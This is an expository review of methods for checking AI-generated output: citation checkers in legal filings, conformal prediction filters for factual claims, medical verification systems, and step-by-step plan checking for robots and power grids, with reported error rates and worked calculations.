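| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The models almost always flagged citations to an unrelated case. When a citation gave the wrong page, they often accepted it because the page was about the right topic. Prompting them to check whether the cited page supported the claim helped, but also made them flag more valid citations. They did better on legal briefs, where the best model caught 82.7% of wrong pages.

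If a brief has 50 citations and two of them point to pages that do not support the argument, GPT-5.4 would flag about six of the 48 good citations and one of the two bad ones, at its rates for court opinions. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would save a lot of time but would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.598²) of missing at least one error, assuming that the model's verdicts on the two bad citations are independent.

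Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be correct answers, since another page of the same opinion can support the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels for court opinions 88% of the time, in a sample of only 23 citations. Verma does not claim that the altered citations resemble the errors AI makes when drafting. Newer models may well score higher, but their verdicts would still not be proofs.

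False claims about a case can also be hard to spot. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) includes false claims that a court declined to address an argument, when the decision never discusses that argument. A checker has to read the whole decision to confirm or refute such a claim, because finding one matching passage is not enough.

A case can support the point it is cited for and still be useless because a later court has overturned it. Commercial services called citators track whether cases have been overturned, and Free Law Project is building a free one.

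### Citation checkers and what courts require

Several companies now sell tools that combine these checks. BriefCatch's RealityCheck looks up cases and federal statutes in a database, then uses AI models to assess the quotations and whether each source supports the point, according to IT Brief Australia. Clearbrief's Cite Check Report, which works inside Microsoft Word, flags missing cases and citations with a low "semantic score", according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). The score measures how closely the source matches the claim in meaning. The company says the tool can't invent anything because it doesn't use generative AI. But it can still approve a wrong citation, and a source on the right topic might score well for the same reason that such sources misled Verma's models.

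These descriptions come from the companies and do not include error rates. The agent that Liu and colleagues tested had an overall recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%, which together imply that only about 41% of its flags were right. Some of the flags counted as false alarms were useful, because the agent found more than ten real citation errors in the original briefs, which lawyers had filed before AI drafting became common.

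Courts increasingly require someone to check citations, but they have not accepted software as a substitute for a person. In *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida required everyone who signs a filing to vouch that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also covers people without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review. Guidelines from the federal court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma require a human to verify the authorities and call reliance on automated output alone "insufficient". *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) reports that a federal court in North Carolina reached a similar conclusion about citation-checking software. Its standing order required a lawyer, or a paralegal working under one, to verify the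 citations.

This caution makes sense for checking whether a case supports a claim, where the measured error rates are high. It makes less sense for checking whether the case exists, where a program is faster than a person and less likely to overlook a wrong digit. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the court's filing system automatically reject any brief that lacks one. The copy would act as a certificate only if the system also compared it with a trusted database. In *Mata*, for example, the lawyers submitted opinions written by ChatGPT when the judge asked for copies of the missing cases.

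## Statistical guarantees: filtering claims with conformal prediction

The citation checkers' error rates come from past tests and put no limit on the errors in the next brief. Conformal prediction can supply such a limit, even when the checker is poor. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those that score too low. Under an assumption explained below, all the remaining claims are true with a probability that the user chooses in advance.

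The method needs past answers in which someone has labelled every claim. It can handle ordinary prose because it doesn't need rules written in logic.

### Setting the threshold

The developer collects n past questions with the model's answers. A language model splits each answer into claims and a scoring program gives each claim a score, here between 0 and 1, that is meant to be higher for claims more likely to be true. People then label the claims. Suppose one answer contains these four:

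| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | true |
| B | 0.80 | true |
| C | 0.60 | false |
| D | 0.40 | true |

If the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.60, this answer has no false claims left. Any lower threshold would keep C, which is false, so 0.60 is the candidate threshold for this question. In general, the candidate is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if the answer has no false claims. At 0.60 the filter also deletes D, which is true, because it uses only the scores.

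The developer sorts the n candidates from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate the user will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 candidates. If that candidate is 0.85, only claim A survives in the answer above. Nine of the 99 past questions have higher candidates (assuming no ties), so their answers would still contain a false claim after filtering.

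For a new question, Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two candidates are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The filter is therefore barely safer than the user asked for, and at α = 0.1 about one answer in ten will contain a false claim.

A small α requires many labelled questions. If n is less than 1/α − 1, then k is larger than n, no candidate is strict enough, and the filter has to delete everything. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would require at least 999,999 labelled questions.

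### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

The proof assumes only that the past questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, like cards from a shuffled deck. It requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the scores. Exchangeability fails if, for example, the past questions come from a children's hospital and the new one comes from a care home.

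The new question also has a candidate threshold, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the new answer. If the questions are exchangeable and all 100 candidates are sorted from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to land in any position, so it lands in the first 90 with probability 90%. In that case, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which is the filter's threshold, and every false claim in the new answer scores too low to pass the filter.

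The guarantee holds even if the scores are random numbers, but the filter would then delete far more true claims to meet it.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of past questions the developer might have collected, and the one set they have may be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 questions, the true probability typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 questions by about 1 point. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their small datasets into 25 questions for calibration (setting the threshold) and 25 for testing, and the results varied by about 9 points from split to split.

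### What the filter did to GPT-4's answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google. They scored each claim by having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counting how many of those answers contained the claim. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, fewer than a third were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of answers free of false claims from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims.

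In one biography, of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his date of birth and a claim about three award nominations but kept his newspaper and the subjects he wrote about, so the answer was still usable. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one that makes fewer mistakes would need less filtering. If at least 90 of the 99 past answers contained no false claims, the threshold would be 0 and the filter would delete nothing.

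Whether a claim counts as "true" depends on who labels it. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo label medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had written. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, even where they are wrong.

The trusted base also includes the component that turns the surviving claims back into prose. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that a language model used for this step may add new claims that the filter has not scored.

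### What the average hides

A success rate of 90% over all questions could mean 95% on nine-tenths of them and 45% on the rest. Cherian and colleagues found similar unevenness when they tested the standard filter on biographies of 8,516 people. It did much worse on people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, probably because the model's training data contained less about them. In medicine, the filter might do worse on questions about rare diseases for the same reason.

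Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* when they set a single threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks. The filter met its target overall, but it was stricter than necessary for inventions and too lenient for landmarks.

### True but empty answers

Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. To meet a 90% guarantee, the standard filter deleted nearly the whole answer. Across their medical questions, it kept 24% of the claims on average.

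An answer with no claims left satisfies the guarantee, since it contains nothing false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied how much better the filter looks when empty answers count as correct. They gave each model a reference text with the information it needed, so an empty answer was always a failure of the system. At strict settings, the filter often removed every claim. They recommend also reporting how many answers still have content and how many of those contain no false claims.

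Those two numbers can matter a great deal. Suppose that out of 100 answers at α = 0.1, the filter empties 60, leaves 30 with only true claims and leaves 10 with at least one false claim. The guarantee holds, because 90 of the 100 contain nothing false. But 10 of the 40 non-empty answers contain a false claim, so a reader who receives a non-empty answer has a 25% chance of receiving a false claim. If the system asks the model again whenever an answer is empty, and the new attempts turn out the same way on average, a quarter of all users will end up with a false claim. That exceeds the 10% the guarantee allows, so retrying invalidates the guarantee, just as it invalidated the error rate of the simple checker at the start.

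The guarantee also does not cover what the filter removes. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer comparing two drugs that correctly states that one of them, alprazolam, is more likely to cause dependence. If a filter removed that statement, the remaining claims could all be true, but the patient would still be missing the most important one.

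Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in order to keep more text. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, limits the expected share of false claims instead of the chance that there are any. With a limit of 10%, every ten-claim answer could contain one false claim. For the biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer, because their scores were so poor that a stricter rule would have left little text. Such guarantees may be acceptable for holiday tips, but not for discharge letters, where a single wrong dose could harm a patient.

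### When use differs from calibration

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. They set thresholds using the claims Mohri and Hashimoto labelled in GPT-4's answers, then applied those thresholds to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest in mathematics. A company makes a similar change whenever it moves its chatbot to a new model and keeps the old threshold.

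In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the success rate fell sharply. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration data restored the success rate but left far more answers empty. With too few, the filter still missed its target by a wide margin.

The threshold can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top choices, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Most of their tests used multiple-choice questions, for which conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a filtered text. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right option.

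Changing a model's temperature after calibration can remove the right answer from the set. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the calibrated rule keeps every option above 25%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The second option then drops out of the set, even if it is the right answer.

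Doula and Mühlhäuser tried 12 combinations of settings on eight small models. The table shows average coverage for one low-temperature combination, with the threshold taken from either that combination or one of the other 11. The target was 90%.

| Test | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
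| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The effect was hard to predict, because the same type of change caused a large drop for one model and test and a small drop or a rise for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test claim filters, but a filter whose score is based on repeated answers also depends on the temperature, so it is likely to fail in a similar way.

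They fix this by calibrating under every combination of settings and using the threshold that keeps the most options. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. It also depends on the operator having calibrated under whatever settings the system ends up using.

Other people can also break the assumption by changing the model's input. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them answers attributed to other models. When those answers were unanimous and wrong, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. On a vulnerable subgroup of questions, it fell from 87% to 47%. Average coverage in that test was 76%, so an operator who watched only the average would have badly underestimated the problem.

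The size of the drop depended on the model. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-9B stayed at 90% and Qwen-7B fell to 61%. These are small open models. Newer ones may resist the pressure better, but a calibration in which they answered alone can't show whether they do.

Larger drops in coverage can also cause wrong actions. Some systems act on their own when the set contains one option and ask a person when it contains more. Hu and Su looked at questions where the pressure had changed the models' combined answer from right to wrong. On about 12% of these, the set had shrunk to one wrong option, so such a system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For the largest single model they tested, the figure was 71%.

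### Guarantees for groups of questions

A developer can deal with uneven results by calibrating separately for each group of questions. Noh and colleagues do this for groups such as types of medical question, and prove that the probability is at least 1 − α within every group. The proof assumes that past and new questions are exchangeable within each group and that the developer fixed the grouping rule in advance. Each group also needs its own labelled questions, and at α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine would get only empty answers.

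Cherian and colleagues also offer guarantees for groups. Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual question and still give useful answers. Coverage may therefore be 90% for heart patients as a group but much lower for pregnant heart patients, unless the method also treats them as a group.

Their second idea is to let the promised probability vary. The filter is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that none of the kept claims are false. For the shingles question, it kept almost the whole answer and reported 63%. Most of the reported probabilities were between 50% and 85%, and they matched the observed rates well. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes work needs a fixed error rate. A doctor would probably prefer an answer marked 63% to an unexplained blank, but would still have to check the answer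 before using it.

Rubashevskii and colleagues adjust the threshold for each prompt, using a small model trained on earlier questions. In tests, this made the results more even across topics. They prove only that the guarantee holds on average, so the evenness may not carry over to new topics.

### Correcting for a change of domain

When the mix of questions changes, a developer can weight the calibration questions to match the new mix. Suppose 10% of the calibration questions are about children, compared with 40% of the new ones. Each calibration question about children then gets a weight of 4 (40/10), and every other calibration question gets a weight of 2/3 (60/90).

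Real prompts differ in too many ways to list, so *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Old prompts that look more like new ones get more weight. On a test covering many academic subjects, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method.

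The developer needs a batch of new questions for this but no labels for them. The method must also assume that similar questions have similarly reliable answers in both domains. If new patients ask the same questions but their doctors use a drug on which the model is less reliable, the weights will not reflect it. The weights also cannot repair the failure that Hu and Su found, because the questions there were identical before and after, so every weight would be 1.

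### Recalibrating in use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, updates the threshold after each case. It replaces the fixed α with a working value:

new value = old value + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 if the last case was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, an error lowers the working value by 0.018, which makes the next threshold stricter. A success raises it by 0.002. Nine successes cancel out one error, so the error rate settles at about 10% in the long run. This works without exchangeability, even if the cases keep changing.

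*Green SARC* (2026) used this method in a system that controls the cost of AI agents' work. When the conversations switched from short to long, a fixed threshold gave 98.8% coverage against a target of 90%, so the system was rejecting work needlessly. Updating the threshold brought coverage back to 90.0%.

This method works well for costs because the system learns the true figure as soon as a job ends. For a medical answer, someone has to check every claim, which may happen weeks later or never. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so a burst of errors can still occur just after a change.

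An operator who expects a particular change can instead collect new labels and calibrate again. Hu and Su did this with examples of models under pressure, and overall coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when the set contains a single option would have done so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before any pressure. The operator also has to know in advance which questions will come under pressure, and an operator who knew that could remove the misleading answers instead.

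### Better scores

With perfect scores, the filter would delete only false claims, so better scores reduce the loss of useful text more directly than any change to the threshold. Cherian and colleagues learned how to combine four existing scores, which raised the share of medical claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39%. Noh and colleagues combined scores from several language models and also kept more true claims than earlier methods.

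Larger models do not necessarily give better scores. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Both kinds of score failed when plausible false claims were mixed in.

Filtering a chain of reasoning needs more care, because one step may depend on another. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" has no support if the filter has deleted "p² = 2q²". A variant called coherent factuality keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step depends on. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that with hand-made scores, this variant deletes up to 60% of true claims at levels above 90%. With their learned scores, it kept up to 141% more claims on competition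 mathematics. The method requires knowing which steps depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this information may not be available in practice.

The guarantee still holds with learned scores as long as the developer sets the threshold on questions that weren't used to learn them. Otherwise the scores will look better on the calibration questions than on new ones, and the threshold will be too lenient. Learning the scores therefore uses up labelled answers that could have gone into calibration, and these are expensive in specialist fields.

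## Medicine: checking clinical text, prescriptions and diagnoses

Conformal filters set their threshold from labelled past answers. Most other medical checkers compare a text with information about the specific drug, device or patient, such as a pharmacy's catalogue of drugs and how people take them, or a hospital's notes on the patient. For a new diagnosis, there may be only general guidelines to compare with, so the check is weaker.

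### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

Doctors often write prescription directions in shorthand or leave parts out. A pharmacy technician retypes them as instructions a patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist then reviews them. A typing mistake can be fatal, for example if it leads a patient to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week. When a pharmacist catches a mistake and sends the directions back, the pharmacy counts it as a near miss.

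Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests directions to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy. It works in three stages:

1. Fixed rules put the doctor's text into a standard form.
2. A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information. Its training data came from 1,000 directions that experts had labelled.
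3. Software assembles these parts into a direction, with help from a drug catalogue.

The software makes no suggestion if the parts conflict with the catalogue, if any part has several values, if there is a dose but no verb, if the frequency is missing, or if a tablet or capsule has no dose. These rules are exact, but they check only what the language model extracted. If the model misread "weekly" as "daily", the direction would pass all five rules unless the catalogue fixed the frequency for that drug.

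Reviewers compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million past directions, using 1,200 prescriptions. The other model's suggestions would have led to 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC's. MEDIC's advantage came entirely from abstaining on about 20% of the prescriptions, where the other model still produced confident directions and many more of them were wrong. On the prescriptions for which MEDIC did make a suggestion, the other model would have led to 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC.

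When Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may explain part of the fall. Near misses include only the mistakes that pharmacists catch, so the count would also fall if pharmacists trusted the suggestions and reviewed them less carefully. The figure therefore does not show how many errors reached patients.

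MEDIC also compares the technician's version with the doctor's, part by part, and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors, all of which pharmacists had already caught. Pais and colleagues report that its performance differed in live use but give no figure. They also excluded directions with more than one dose or time, such as one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime. These make up less than 2% of directions but are more prone to error.

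Newer research covers more of the pharmacist's job, including checking whether a drug suits the patient's condition and whether it interacts with other drugs. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, language models still fall short of pharmacists. The paper cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together found significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

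### Damage reports and device requirements

HAIMEDA, the system for damage reports on medical devices, also has exact fields to compare, and it caught a larger share of the errors in those fields than in free text.

Sigloch and Benzmüller also check the input before the language model writes anything, because a model with too little information may invent the rest. To describe the damage, the system needs the device's category and either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. Otherwise it writes nothing. The check only tests whether these fields are filled in, so a program can always give a definite answer, but it would accept a wrong serial number.

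In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) check the written requirements for a device's software. Their system, VERIMED, uses a language model to translate each requirement into logic five times and an SMT solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not equivalent, the requirement is probably ambiguous.

In one example, a requirement gives a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C for the fluid in a dialysis machine. One translation excludes both endpoints, another includes both, and a third excludes only 33°C. The solver returns those two temperatures as points where the translations disagree. A language model then rewrites the requirement until all the translations agree, and a person reviews the new wording.

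VERIMED flagged 12 of 64 dialysis requirements in this way, and after rewriting, the translations of all 12 agreed. The person's review is still necessary, because the model may have settled on a meaning the manufacturer did not intend. The method also misses an ambiguity if all five translations happen to reflect the same reading.

The solver also looks for requirements that the others make unnecessary, and it found two. One of these applies when the pressure in the patient's vein falls below a limit, which can't happen if the machine meets a separate requirement to keep the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. But a real machine can fail to maintain the pressure, and the low-pressure requirement may exist for that situation. Hall and Eiers therefore treat such findings as matters for an engineer to investigate.

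A language model also answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in particular situations. The solver accepted 55.4% of its first answers. Acceptance rose to 80.0% when feedback named the requirements the model had violated and it could try again, and to 98.5% when the feedback also included a concrete counterexample. Because the solver both gave the feedback and marked the answers, the last figure measures agreement with the translated requirements, not whether those requirements keep patients safe.

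### Comparing a summary with the patient's record

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened during a hospital stay. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system to check such summaries against the patient's own notes:

1. A language model splits the summary into separate statements.
2. Search software finds the facts in the notes that are most relevant to each statement, up to 50 of them.
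3. A language model labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

In one case, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. The notes showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported".

For the main test, clinicians labelled statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians per statement. Their majority view usually counted as the right answer. The table shows the results for AI-written summaries.

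| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the consensus | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

VeriFact and the clinicians were practically level on single claims. The paper's abstract suggests that the system outperforms the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims. The comparison also favours VeriFact because the system was measured against a consensus and the clinicians against each other, and an individual clinician would probably agree more often with a consensus than with another individual. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of commercial note-writing software, reports that the best result rose slightly to 93.2% in the final version of the study, published in December 2025.

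Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. The statements that matter most are those that at least one clinician marked "not supported", and on these the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time. They probably split two to one in most of these cases, since that split gives one agreeing pair out of three. The majority's view then counted as the correct answer, although the outvoted clinician may have noticed something the others missed.

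Splitting a summary into separate claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, that had found no signs of various conditions. The language model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot detect.

The system did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things from the bedside that were missing from the available notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, explain that the notes came mainly from intensive care at one Boston hospital and left out its ordinary wards. The system may therefore wrongly flag a true detail that a doctor adds to an AI draft.

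### Facts that the summary leaves out

VeriFact cannot detect omissions, which may be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five invented statements.

A checker can look up a summary's statements in the record, but to find a missing fact it has to read the whole record, decide which facts belong in the summary, and look for each one. Nobody has an exact specification for which facts belong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of facts, and their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66.

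Fox and colleagues studied notes like those from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They made a flawed copy of each accurate note by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight versions of an AI judge scored both notes against the transcript. A judge succeeded if it scored the accurate note higher, and a tie counted as half a success, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The judges' success rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

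In practice, a judge sees a single note without an accurate version to compare it with. Under these conditions, none of the eight judges could detect omissions at a usable false-alarm rate. Repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not fix this. However, the judges ran without extended reasoning. One design also did better with a Gemini model, catching about a fifth of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%.

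Changing the task brought a larger improvement. The model first lists the facts established in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions failed to catch an omission when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a finding was left out of the examination section but appeared in the doctor's conclusions.

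The task becomes easier if a person lists the important facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians first listed these facts, and a panel of language models then checked whether summaries included them. The panel's agreement with seven physicians was 0.81 on the same scale, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The method is useful for testing a summarising system, but a hospital could hardly have a doctor write such a list for every patient.

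OmitEHR instead learns what is important from summaries that doctors wrote. Lin and colleagues trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would cover in a summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. CARE, an earlier system, has language models score every sentence and sets its thresholds with a form of conformal prediction.

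Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician judged 5.6 of the ten to be meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. The test did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Because OmitEHR learns from doctors' habits, it is likely to give a low score to any important fact that doctors routinely leave out.

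### Errors already in the record

VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true. But records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied from older notes, and an error can remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a new one. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats it will pass the check, while one that correctly leaves it out may appear incomplete.

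Errors can also enter before the note is written. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. In one consultation, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well. A checker that compared the note with the interpreter's words could not detect this omission.

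Notes written by clinicians are not a reliable reference either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### Diagnosis without an answer to compare

Doctors often have to act on a diagnosis before anyone can confirm it. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, therefore compare the reasoning behind a diagnosis with published clinical guidelines. Their system, GLEAN, checks AI agents that read a patient's history, order tests and name a disease:

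1. Software finds up to three guidelines for the disease the agent named.
2. For each step the agent took, a language model judges whether the step fits the guidelines. The score s is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no".
3. The program converts each score to log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), and adds them up. The last step has full weight, the one before it half, the one before that a quarter, and so on.
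4. A formula fitted to 100 past cases, each labelled right or wrong, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct.

For example, with a single guideline and scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 for three steps, the total is

0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2.20 ≈ 2.54.

A score of 0.5 leaves the total unchanged, and a lower score reduces it. If the resulting probability is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and checks whether the same steps would fit other possible diseases equally well.

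If new cases resemble past ones, about 80 out of 100 diagnoses given a probability of 80% should be right. In tests on patients with three abdominal diseases, the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 7 percentage points on average. The probability reflects only how well the agent's steps fit the guidelines, so it is not a full estimate of the patient's chance of having the disease.

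The accuracy of GLEAN's stated probabilities also depends on how often the agent is right. Half of the diagnoses in the test were correct. Suppose the same was true of the 100 past cases, and the hospital then used GLEAN on harder patients, for whom the agent was right only 20% of the time. Even if the scores of right and wrong diagnoses were distributed as before, the true odds of a correct diagnosis would be a quarter of the stated odds. A stated probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would correspond to true odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69%.

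GLEAN ranked a correct diagnosis above a wrong one about 95% of the time. In one comparison using a single guideline, this figure was 86% with the guideline's full text and 63% with an empty placeholder in its place, so the guidelines contribute much of the information. But among the half of diagnoses that GLEAN rated most likely to be correct, 11% to 13% were wrong. The agents ran on fairly small models, and stronger models might do better.

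The researchers also had an agent diagnose each patient 16 times and kept the diagnosis GLEAN scored highest, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%. Choosing the highest score favours diagnoses that GLEAN overrates, so probabilities calibrated on single attempts are likely to be too high for the chosen diagnoses.

Guidelines can be out of date, and a correct diagnosis may fit them poorly if the patient has unusual symptoms. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated GLEAN 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness, but the study did not measure whether the tool helped them catch more wrong diagnoses.

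### Whether clinicians catch the remaining errors

Hospitals and pharmacies rely on staff to catch what these checkers miss. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI note-writing mostly measure time and workload and do not establish whether doctors catch errors in the notes.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, a quarter to a third of the time. The AI judges, by contrast, were especially bad at noticing omissions.

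*For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, though some of those may have needed no changes.

A rough calculation shows how many omissions might get past both a checker and a doctor. If the checker catches 37% of them, like the better version in Fox and colleagues' test, and the doctor independently catches 30%, the share that remains is

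0.63 × 0.70 ≈ 44%.

The two rates come from different kinds of text, and the calculation assumes that the doctor reads as carefully when a checker has already approved the note. *From authoring to editing* cites a warning that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. A doctor who did so would catch less than 30%, and more omissions would remain.

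## Physical systems: checking plans and commands before they run

When a language model directs a robot, a vehicle or a power grid, its output can have physical effects within seconds. That may leave no time for a person to correct a mistake, as a doctor can with a faulty discharge summary, so each command has to be checked before it runs. The checker needs a specification of what is safe. It also needs a description of how the machine and its surroundings behave, to work out what a command would do.

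### Checking a plan step by step

Planning software describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action starts, and its effects, the changes it makes. Suppose a language model has to plan the repair of a power line. Opening the line's breaker, a large switch, cuts off the current.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker | Breaker closed | Breaker open |
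| Send the crew | Breaker open, crew clear | Crew on the line |
| Repair the line | Crew on the line | Line repaired |
| Recall the crew | Crew on the line | Crew clear |
| Close the breaker | Breaker open, crew clear | Breaker closed |

A model's plan is to open the breaker, send the crew, repair the line and close the breaker. A plan checker simulates the plan from the starting state, testing each action's preconditions before applying its effects. The first three actions pass, but the crew is still on the line when the plan closes the breaker, so the checker rejects the plan and reports the failed condition. If the model adds "recall the crew" before the last step, every action passes and the final state meets the goal.

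The check needs only one pass through the plan, but it assumes that each action has the effects listed in the table. If the real breaker jams, the plan can fail even though it passed the check.

### LLM-Modulo

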